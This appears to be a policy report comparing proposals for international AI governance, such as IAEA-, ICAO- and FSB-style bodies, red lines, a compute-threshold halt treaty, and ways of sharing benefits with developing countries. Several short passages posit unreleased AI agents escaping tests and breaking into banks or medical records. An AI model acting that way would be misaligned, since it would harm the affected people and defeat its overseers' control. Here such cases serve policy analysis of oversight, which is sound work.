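China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it by July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way to cooperate on innovation, widen access to AI in poorer countries and bring national rules closer together. A government that wants training, data centres or cheap models may find this more attractive than tests of systems it doesn't build.

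It is less certain that the organisation will do much. As a platform for cooperation, it needs money and staff before it can help anyone. Nothing in its stated purpose suggests that it could test a Chinese model before release or make a Chinese developer report an incident. A country that joins gains a closer relationship with China, one of the two governments that matter most, but no obvious way to supervise Chinese laboratories. The United States seems very unlikely to join.

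China also hosts a yearly governance meeting alongside its World AI Conference. According to McNeil's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026), Guterres spoke at the opening in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The UN's own Dialogue had ended in Geneva ten days earlier. Because China supports the UN, it will probably present its organisation as a supplement to the UN's work, but officials from small countries will still have one more set of meetings to attend.

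### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and the EU takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its agreements take effect only if members act on them at home. Its main product on frontier AI is the Hiroshima code of conduct.

The G7's leaders met at Évian, France, in mid-June 2026, days after the American order against Anthropic's two models had cut off users in the other six countries. The G7 has no procedure for complaints, so those countries could only ask the United States to reverse the order. The group is small enough to agree on a text quickly, which would also make it a good place to negotiate a promise of notice before any future suspension, if the United States were willing.

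The OECD has a permanent staff and more members, and it is better suited to technical work. Its 2019 AI Principles were the first that governments agreed on, and its definitions of AI incidents and hazards give countries a common vocabulary. It can adopt decisions that bind its members, but on AI it has only made recommendations. China is not a member, so an OECD standard affects Chinese developers only if China copies it or they want to sell in countries that apply it.

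### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024 and is written as a binding treaty. Parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess and reduce risks to these, keep records, give people a way to complain and consider whether to ban some uses. The EU, Britain, the United States (under President Biden) and several others have signed it.

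The convention applies fully to governments and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures", which gives it wide discretion. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security.

The treaty also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception could bring some tests of frontier models under the treaty. If an agent escaped from a test and copied medical records, it would interfere with privacy, so a party would have good reason to say that the treaty covers such tests. The argument would be harder to make if the agent copied a factory's designs, because the treaty protects people's rights and its drafters did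 not have cyberattacks by unreleased models in mind.

The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it applies only to states that have ratified it. The Trump administration is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve a treaty of this kind. The parties' conference can discuss how the treaty is working and ask for reports, but it can't fine a country or inspect a company. Even so, Tucker and colleagues think the UN panel should have built on this convention and other existing instruments instead of dwelling on the weaknesses of frameworks that governments have barely tried.

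### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The summits began with a narrow subject, the dangers of frontier AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration along with the EU. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say when they would stop developing a model. Olson writes in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that the two meetings also led large companies to make specific commitments to let the new safety institutes test their models.

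By the next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, the "AI Safety Summit" had become the "AI Action Summit", and Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. The summit's final *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025) lists access to AI first among its priorities and mentions safety mainly as one of seven adjectives. Olson, an opinion columnist, called the statement vague and noted that about 60 of the more than 100 countries present signed it. The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance.

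India called its February 2026 meeting the "AI Impact Summit". The United States signed the final declaration even though its delegate had rejected global governance of AI while in the same city, so the declaration must have committed the country to little. The summits gained signatures while losing their original subject, which supporters of strict oversight can reasonably see as a decline.

The change also reflects who attended. The governments at Bletchley were a small, invited group, and many of those that joined later need access to AI more urgently than they need protection from models they can't afford. They would stop coming if the summits ignored this. But the summits have no secretariat to follow up on past commitments, so nobody is responsible for checking whether the 16 companies kept the ones they made in Seoul. A future host could return the focus to safety as easily as Paris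 moved it away.

### Functions covered twice, and functions no one has

The clearest duplication is in science. The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both cover AI risks. The countries at Bletchley commissioned the safety report, more than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named an adviser. The overlap is partial, because the safety report covers general-purpose AI and its risks, while the UN panel also looks at subjects such as education and farming. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, which makes the two reports less useful as checks on each other.

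The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, considers the UN panel redundant for a different reason. It thinks UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) already cover the same issues. This seems less convincing, because neither body was set up to give governments a yearly scientific account of frontier models. UNESCO has adopted ethical principles for AI, and the ITU works on technical standards.

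Governments also have more than enough places to talk and sign principles. The United Nations panel lists summits, conferences, standards bodies and the network of safety institutes, calls each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggests that a permanent UN platform might help. Such a platform could give countries left out of the smaller groups a regular seat. But it would add little if governments only repeated the same speeches there, and the Global Dialogue already meets every year.

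Suppose a Canadian developer's unreleased agent gets into a Kenyan bank's computer systems. Both countries signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and belong to the network of safety institutes, but only Canada signed the Paris call. Kenya could ask for help under any of these, but none of them obliges Canada or the developer to warn the bank, or names an office that must answer calls at night.

No forum checks compliance with limits on frontier models, either. The institutes can compare test methods, but they have no right to inspect a data centre. If a laboratory announced that its new model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, several bodies could hold a meeting, and the Security Council could in theory order states to act. But no government has a duty to call that meeting, and governments have not agreed on what result would trigger one. Arranging such a meeting is part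 of the September call's third request, and it may be easier to assign to an existing body than inspection, because it needs only a threshold, a list of contacts and a deadline for meeting.

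## Designs for a new international institution

A body that only had to call that meeting could consist of a duty office and a contact list, but most proposed bodies would do much more. *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them into seven models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight tasks that someone might need to do internationally, then groups them into four possible institutions.

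### What a body might do

The table shows what different institutions could do about the laboratory in the earlier example, whose new model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus.

| Task | What a body could do about the model | Institution in Ho and colleagues | Older body with a similar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the evidence | Report how much such models really help a beginner | Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate panel |
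| Set standards and help countries meet them | Define a test and the safeguards a dangerous model needs; train regulators | Advanced AI Governance Organization | The aviation organisation |
| Check compliance, control inputs | Inspect the laboratory or its regulator; track its chips | The same, possibly | The nuclear agency |
| Do safety research | Look for a way to remove the ability without making the model useless for medicine | AI Safety Project | CERN |
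| Build AI or provide access | Offer members a version without the dangerous ability | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines |
| Respond to emergencies | Warn governments and call them together | None | The Financial Stability Board |

Ho and colleagues' list does not include emergency response, and the literature review found relatively few proposals for it. After the breaches of 2026, it looks like one of the more urgent tasks.

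One institution could do several of these jobs. Ho and colleagues think the commission and the safety project would fit together well, since both need scientists. Other combinations are riskier. A body that offered its own models to members would have a conflict of interest if it also inspected competing developers.

### The nuclear agency

People who want a strong institution usually compare it to the IAEA. A country that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty declares its nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors count the material, seal containers and install cameras. If material goes missing, the agency's board of 35 governments can take the case to the UN Security Council. The country can also get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as power and medicine.

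An AI agency could offer a similar exchange, with chips or models instead of reactors. It could also reassure countries that have no frontier developers. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) wants international technical staff to examine the laboratories' work. He asks why the other 191 countries should not have the assurance that Britain and the United States get from their own institutes' tests.

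Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and a country that gives some away has less of it, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them and leave the original in place. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also makes an exception for the five countries that had the bomb before 1967, which accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, both of which are among those five.

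The agency also gained its powers slowly. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 and it opened in 1957. According to *International AI Institutions*, the agency adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997. AI models change too quickly for an AI agency to take 40 years to develop its powers.

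The review also cites Stewart, who thinks the agency's advisory missions are a better model than its safeguards. On these missions, teams assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. Governments could similarly invite a team to assess how well their laboratories protect model weights, which would not require a treaty.

President Stubb of Finland would personally like a body similar to the IAEA within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. He wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of its link to the UN. His co-sponsor, Støre, hopes the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency will take it up. This flexibility is sensible given Washington's hostility to the UN's work on AI, but it leaves most of the design undecided, because a UN inspectorate and a G20 committee would have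 very different powers.

### OpenAI's changing proposals

OpenAI's leaders have compared AI oversight to nuclear oversight in proposals of very different strength. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues called for an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In February 2026 Altman said the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

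In May OpenAI suggested a body led by the United States with China as a member. It would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane said governments could create it by linking the American testing institute with its counterparts abroad, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Many of these institutes already belong to one network, so the main change would be adding China. It was unclear whether the White House would accept that.

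Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that AI executives and heads of government at the G7 summit in June discussed Altman's idea of an international forum, potentially led by the United States. Altman set out the idea in the Financial Times in July. According to SiliconANGLE, the forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. It could also act as a check on the laboratories and the commercial pressure on them to race. Altman named aviation rules, financial standards and the IAEA as models, but these differ greatly in their power to compel compliance.

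Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the standards should be enforceable and that governments and civil society should help write them. OpenAI's September paper, by contrast, ruled out licensing and mandatory review. OpenAI is therefore proposing much less compulsion at the international level than Altman did in 2023, perhaps because it has adjusted its proposals to what the US government might accept.

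### The aviation organisation

ICAO, whose audits inspired the plan to certify countries, also has a useful way of setting standards. A council of 36 elected states adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a country that does not follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. Governments signed ICAO's founding treaty in December 1944, and the permanent organisation began work in April 1947.

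Suppose an AI body adopted a test for loss of control and Japan did not want to use it. Japan would publicly declare that it was not using the test, and the EU could then decide whether to rely on Japanese test results. The disagreement would not hold up work on the other standards.

Aviation has a much firmer technical basis than AI, though. Its standards draw on decades of crash investigations, and manufacturers take years to develop a new aircraft. AI developers release several models a year, and testers have not yet agreed on how many attempts a model should get. Ho and colleagues suggest that a governance organisation work with faster expert bodies, since international standard-setting tends to be slow.

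*We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for tests and incident reports, train regulators, and give governments a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Its name resembles the IAEA's, but its duties are closer to ICAO's. Chesterman and Hall, who both sat on the UN's AI advisory body, criticise Altman for leaving the UN out of his plan.

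One proposal would start with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies. It lists Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states among the countries that could lead. The United States and China would eventually be indispensable but "should not be permitted to hold the entire process hostage".

Such a coalition could train regulators and agree on a reporting form fairly soon. Getting access to models before release would be harder, because the companies could refuse. Chesterman and Hall call AI governance primarily a public-private problem rather than an East-West one. That is a fair description of the 2026 breaches, but the two governments that might stay out have the most authority over the companies involved.

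### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. The G20 created it in April 2009, less than seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, by enlarging a forum that had existed for ten years. The board decides by consensus and cannot bind its members, but it still has some influence. Each year it names the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

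An AI board could publish a list of models or developers that need extra safeguards. The United States and the EU would each apply their own laws to the companies on the list. China might find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors.

The weakness of this design is that the board relies on national regulators with strong powers. A banking regulator can restrict or close a bank, but few governments can stop a company from using its own model. When the board was created, finance ministers had also just been through the kind of crisis they wanted to prevent. The AI incidents of 2026 caused far smaller losses, so governments might more readily ignore an AI board's advice. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister who signed the September call, chaired the board from 2011 to 2018 and knows its limits well.

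According to *International AI Institutions*, Bremmer and Suleyman have proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" similar to the Financial Stability Board. It would coordinate national regulators and could block uploads of highly dangerous open models. The Financial Stability Board has no comparable power, so the new board's name makes the proposal sound milder than it is.

### The climate panel

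Two UN bodies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. The panel published its first report in 1990, two years before governments agreed on the UN climate convention. It assesses published scientific research but does none of its own. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers.

The UN's AI panel already does much the same job, so a second panel would add little. The existing panel lacks data because companies keep much of the evidence about their models to themselves. Mulgan and colleagues propose a Global AI Observatory with a standard database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems. The observatory could give the panel facts it cannot find in journals, if governments required developers to report them.

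### CERN and Intelsat

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, five years after it was first proposed. It let them share machines that none of them would have built on their own. AI researchers also need machines that they could not build on their own. LAION, a group that promotes open AI research, has called for a public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. At the price xAI paid for its Colossus supercomputer, the hardware alone would cost about $3.5 billion.

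The comparison with CERN fails on openness. CERN's founding convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. That suits particle physics, but publishing a method of getting around a model's safeguards would be reckless. A joint laboratory would also need access to the companies' models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments to reduce this loss. They add that some research needs a model's weights but doesn't need the newest model, so a laboratory could start with older models.

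Intelsat shows how countries can own a technology together. Eleven countries set it up in August 1964 to run communications satellites, and its first satellite was in orbit the following April. Each member's vote depended on how much it had invested. The American member, Comsat, began with about 61% and managed the system. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%.

Accepting American control at first probably helped Intelsat start quickly, and governments negotiated a fairer arrangement once it worked. A shared AI company could follow the same course. But the United States needed foreign partners for satellites, because an international call needs a ground station at the other end. OpenAI needs no foreign partner to train a model, and existing shareholders would want a high price for their companies. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and later helped set up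 a rival network, as China might do with AI. (How Intelsat divided its income is a question about benefit sharing.)

### Red lines

An international body can also enforce a ban. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In early December, governments were not close to agreement. The call lets governments choose the lines, but says the lines should build on existing frameworks and companies' promises.

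To enforce a red line, governments must be able to tell when someone has crossed it. A ban on "AI that helps terrorists" would be easy to sign but almost impossible to apply, because even ordinary information, such as a map, can help terrorists. A ban on releasing any model that lets more than, say, 5% of beginners complete a harmless substitute for a dangerous experiment would be much clearer. Governments would have to agree on the experiment and on who may run it, much as they would for a common standard. National regulators could handle most of the enforcement, but countries would still need someone to settle disputes over whether a model had crossed the line.

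### A draft agreement to halt development

The most detailed ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group whose leaders expect superintelligence (in the older sense of AI far beyond human ability) to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted 15 articles for a halt that could last for decades. Its rules on new models depend on training compute:

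- Below 10²² operations, developers may train freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, the agreement bans training.

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have exceeded it. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not add more than 10²³ operations of training to them.

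The agreement would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the assumptions used earlier for the sample treaty rule, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²². An unmonitored owner could therefore evade the approval rule much more easily than the ban.

Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that uses about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help detect violations.

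The United States and China would initially run the agreement through an Executive Council, in which each would have a veto. Other countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions, with military strikes as a last resort.

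A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. That might work for a small country, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China comply.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up some benefits of AI, end the United States' lead and create powers that governments could abuse, and that the political will for it does not exist. They argue for it because they see a serious risk of extinction, which they say many experts put at around 10%, and believe that developers will not learn to control superintelligence in time. A reader who accepts both claims could find the draft proportionate. One who expects safety research to succeed within a few years would probably prefer a shorter pause and would struggle to justify a ban on research. Scher and colleagues answer that five years might be enough,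 but nobody can be confident of it.

They also outline a gradual path to the agreement. It begins with a joint declaration in which the United States and China promise, among other things, not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries could make that promise without accepting anything else in the draft.

### Who votes and who pays

The older bodies gave different answers to the questions any new one would face.

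| Body | Who votes | Who pays | What it can compel | How long it took to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 35 governments on its board, one vote each | Members, by assessed shares | Inspections, where a state has agreed to them | 4 years from proposal to opening |
| ICAO | 36 elected states on its council | Members, by assessed shares | Little by itself; other states can ban flights | Over 2 years from treaty to permanent body |
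| Financial Stability Board | Members, by consensus | Mostly the Bank for International Settlements | Nothing | Under 7 months after Lehman's collapse |
| Climate panel | Governments, by consensus | Voluntary donors | Nothing | 2 years from creation to first report |
| CERN | Member states, one vote each | Members, by national income | Contributions from members | 5 years from proposal to founding |
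| Intelsat, at first | Owners, by investment | Owners, by investment | Terms for using its satellites | 8 months from agreement to first satellite |

The AI proposals are vaguer about who would decide and who would pay. SiliconANGLE describes Altman's forum as US-led but mentions neither a voting rule nor a budget. Chesterman and Hall want every region represented but do not say who would pay. The Finnish-Norwegian call leaves both questions to later negotiations, and the red-lines call does not address them. Scher and colleagues answer both, with council members making the decisions and paying the regular budget, but governments are less likely to adopt their proposal soon than any of the others.

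Voting rules will be hard to settle. If votes followed the shares of computing power given earlier (75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else), the United States would win every vote alone. The two countries that build most frontier models would together have only about 1% of the votes if each of the UN's 193 members had one.

A compromise voting rule could require support from countries that together have at least 86% of the compute. Either the United States or China could then block a decision alone, because all the other countries would have at most 85%, but the remaining countries could not block one even together. To give them a say, the rule could also require support from a majority of members. Countries would have to update the compute shares regularly, and they might build data centres partly to gain votes.

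Whoever funds the institution can gain influence over it. If one country covers a quarter of the budget and stops paying, the institution may have to cut its staff by a quarter. Voluntary donations are even less secure. In the literature review, Chowdhury suggests unconditional payments from AI companies. A 0.1% levy on a combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. Governments should probably collect it, so that a company could not withhold its share after an unwelcome finding.

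### Powers and speed

Ho and colleagues describe a range of monitoring options. The least intrusive is for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) goes further and checks whether governments regulate properly. Inspecting data centres would be the most intrusive. It is harder to get countries to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

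Governments have sometimes set up international institutions quickly. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, written by a former OECD chief of staff, cites the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989. In both cases, governments focused on the problem instead of looking for a perfect institution. But both groups began with a few countries that already worked together, and neither had to inspect a rival's most valuable technology.

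How soon a new body could start work depends on what governments want it to do. A small office attached to the network of AI safety institutes could receive incident reports and call meetings within months, if its members agreed to fund it. Inspections would take years to set up. Governments could start with the office without committing to inspections, but they might then treat it as enough and never give it further powers.

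A useful precedent for the office is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which *International AI Institutions* lists among the less explored examples. Governments negotiated it after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, adopted it that September, and brought it into force in October. It requires countries to warn others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. An AI version would also have to require companies to inform their own governments. Negotiators could draft it now instead of waiting for an accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

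## Spreading the benefits

A convention on AI accidents would need signatures from many governments that build no frontier models and worry more about being left without them than about accidents. In the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments put capacity-building ahead of safety, unlike most other groups. A government that sees oversight as a way to keep AI from its people can refuse to sign, or sign and do very little. Advocates of common rules therefore have a practical reason, as well as any moral one, to care who benefits from frontier AI.

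### What developing countries asked for

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects this and other statements from the same period. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said more bluntly that "we refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

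The Democratic Republic of Congo backed a fund for capacity-building and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. It mines most of the world's cobalt, which gives it some bargaining power, though cobalt matters far more for batteries than for chips. India defended each country's right to develop its own models, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed any regulation of AI in advance. No single offer would satisfy all these governments. A grant for computing power might persuade the Congolese government, but it would do little for India if the same agreement limited what Indian developers could train.

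Many developing countries want more than permission to use someone else's model. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs of the Geneva dialogue saw growing agreement on the need to build "capacity, not access alone". South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, goes further in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026). It wants these countries to control how others mine their national data and to receive a fair share of the proceeds.

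South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that "no country or individual is excluded from the fundamental benefits of AI". He also suggested a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which people would benefit from AI through health care, social security, work, housing and culture. His mention of individuals is useful, because a country can gain from AI while most of its people do not.

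### Whether anyone owes them a share

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from technologies like advanced AI. They support this with two examples. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors adopted forceps only after a Flemish surgeon demonstrated his own version in 1723. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free.

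One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments is based on human rights. If a technology is the only way, or the best feasible way, to meet a basic need such as health care, people without it have a claim to it that can override the owner's wish to keep it exclusive. They accept that most uses of AI may not yet meet this test, and that the claim weakens once people's basic needs are met. The argument would support sharing a diagnostic tool with a clinic that has no doctor much more strongly than giving a software company a cheaper coding assistant. They add four other arguments, based on beneficence, the luck of where a person is born, humanity's shared stock of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. They think the five arguments together cover most cases, though none does so alone.

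Rich governments may find self-interest more persuasive. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) points out that a country that shares its AI can gain customers for its companies and allies for its policies. The paper distinguishes three things a country could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and money.

### Assured access to models

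Markets already spread access to models quite widely. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered their chatbots in all but about ten countries, and the price of using a model has been falling fast. If that continues, subsidies may pay for access that people would have gained anyway. But in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country.

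Developers could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. The developer would bear the cost or pass it on to its richer customers through higher prices. Some of those customers would probably use software that disguises their location to get the lower price. Governments could also help foreign buyers pay. The US Export-Import Bank finances purchases of American AI technology by poorer countries, but Dennis and colleagues report that it approved only about $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023.

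Price makes no difference to people who are offline. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023. The AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July 2026, has made the world's 2.2 billion offline people its priority. According to Tanner and colleagues, its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria and Singapore and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. These members could get networks built, but several of the companies would also profit from the new customers, so governments should compare the commission's advice with what other suppliers offer.

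A supplier can also withdraw access, as the United States showed in June. At the Geneva dialogue, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. A contract could require a developer to give a year's notice before ending its service and to leave a reserve copy of an older model with a neutral host. The contract would still need an exception for newly discovered dangers, and a government could misuse that exception, but the reserve copy would keep a hospital running while access was cut off.

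The market may also neglect people whose needs are unusual. The Frontier AI Collaborative outlined in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* would obtain or build models for these people and work with local businesses and charities to find out what they need. Member states and development agencies would fund it. It could end up building tools that appeal to donors but go unused, though local partners could help prevent this.

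### Computing centres and training

More than 150 countries have no computing hubs for AI, as Camelli and de Mooij (2026) note in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Neighbouring countries could share the cost of one centre and give researchers, companies and ministries time on its machines. Donors could instead buy credits from a commercial cloud provider. Credits are quicker to arrange and easy to increase, and the provider can check whether anyone is using them to train a dangerous model, but it can also cancel them and leave the recipient without access. A country keeps a centre built on its own territory, although it still needs foreign chips to replace the old ones.

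Chips are of little use without reliable electricity, suitable data and engineers. A thousand H100s would cost about $30 million at the price given earlier, not including a building to house them. If the country receiving them has only a few people who can use them, most of that money is wasted. Dennis and colleagues therefore doubt the value of sharing a large amount of only one resource.

Training people is cheaper, but they may then leave the country. Reportedly, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Donors and companies that pay for courses should also pay for local jobs, perhaps through research grants. A company's courses may favour its own products, so a government would do well to choose the curriculum itself.

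Officials need training too. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Training probably strengthens oversight more than any other way of sharing benefits, because an official who has learned to assess a model for the health service can also understand a foreign test result or an incident report.

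### Open-weight releases

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up some sales, while the people who download the model pay only for the computing power to run it. A university in Dhaka could adapt the model to Bengali and keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decided. People with hardware and technical skills benefit first, and others benefit only if those people build something useful. Recipients also cannot count on future releases, because a developer may stop publishing its best models when they become more valuable.

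The main objection to publishing models is that nobody can take back a dangerous one. Developers could limit this risk by publishing models somewhat behind the frontier, after tests have found no serious danger. They could publish narrow tools more freely, such as one that identifies crop diseases from photographs, because these give little help to an attacker. A poor farmer may also find such a tool more useful than the newest general-purpose model.

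### A global fund

Guterres wants a Global Fund on AI to give every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" (quoted in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*). His 2025 report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with hardly any computing power or expertise to those that develop frontier models. In the two lowest tiers, investors usually can't earn enough to justify the risk, so the report recommends using taxes, charities or aid to pay for a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services. Countries in higher tiers can attract more private money.

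In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion. Divided equally among 150 countries, that would be $20 million each, enough to buy about 670 H100s with nothing left for a building or power supply. It could pay for a useful training programme and a modest data centre, but it would not let a country compete with OpenAI or Alibaba.

Equal shares per country would also be strange, since twenty million dollars is about 9 cents for each person in Nigeria and $2,000 for each person in Tuvalu. Allocating the money by population would solve that but leave Tuvalu with a few thousand dollars, less than the price of one H100. A fixed minimum with a supplement for each inhabitant would be fairer, and the smallest countries could pool their shares in a regional centre.

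Donors may not provide the $3 billion. In January 2026 Guterres warned that the UN was at risk of "imminent financial collapse", and *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) notes that development aid is also shrinking sharply. Even in 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

Camelli and de Mooij propose a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. Companies might give computing time more readily than cash, since idle chips earn them nothing. The fund should value that time at what it costs the company. Otherwise, a donor could claim to have given $100 million when it had spent $20 million.

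### Shares in developers

A fund with its own income would depend less on donors. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposal called an AI Growth Bond. In an international version, a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends across countries. If AI made these companies enormously rich while putting many people out of work, the fund would grow just when people needed it.

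Buying shares would be expensive. One per cent of a company worth $1 trillion costs $10 billion, more than three times what Guterres asked for. Companies could donate shares instead. When OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, it removed its cap on investors' returns, and the charity that controls it received about a quarter of the shares. The charity can use this wealth for the public good, but foreign governments have no claim to it.

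A shared company could also divide its gains unequally. Intelsat paid out its income in proportion to investment but charged every country the same rates, so poor members gained mainly through the price of the service. An AI company with public owners could likewise charge everyone low prices and pay dividends to its investors.

Public ownership could also weaken oversight. If 100 governments relied on OpenAI's dividends for their health budgets, they might hesitate to support a rule that delayed its next model. An independent manager could hold the shares without a vote, as some national investment funds do, but the governments would still want the income.

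### A levy on exceptional profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests that AI developers commit to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them, before they know whether they will earn them. As with an income tax, the rate is higher for higher slices of profit, but the slices are set as shares of world output. In the preliminary version, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice from 0.1% to 1%, 20% on the slice from 1% to 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

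Suppose a company's yearly profit equals 2% of world output, and take world output to be $120 trillion, roughly its level in 2026.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Profit in the slice | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 2% | $1,200 billion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Total | $2,400 billion | | $250.8 billion |

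The company would give away about 10% of its profit and keep more than $2.1 trillion. If the money were split equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $30 a year. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, and if the money went only to them, each would get about $300 a year, or 83 cents a day. The choice of recipients therefore matters about as much as the share of profit given away.

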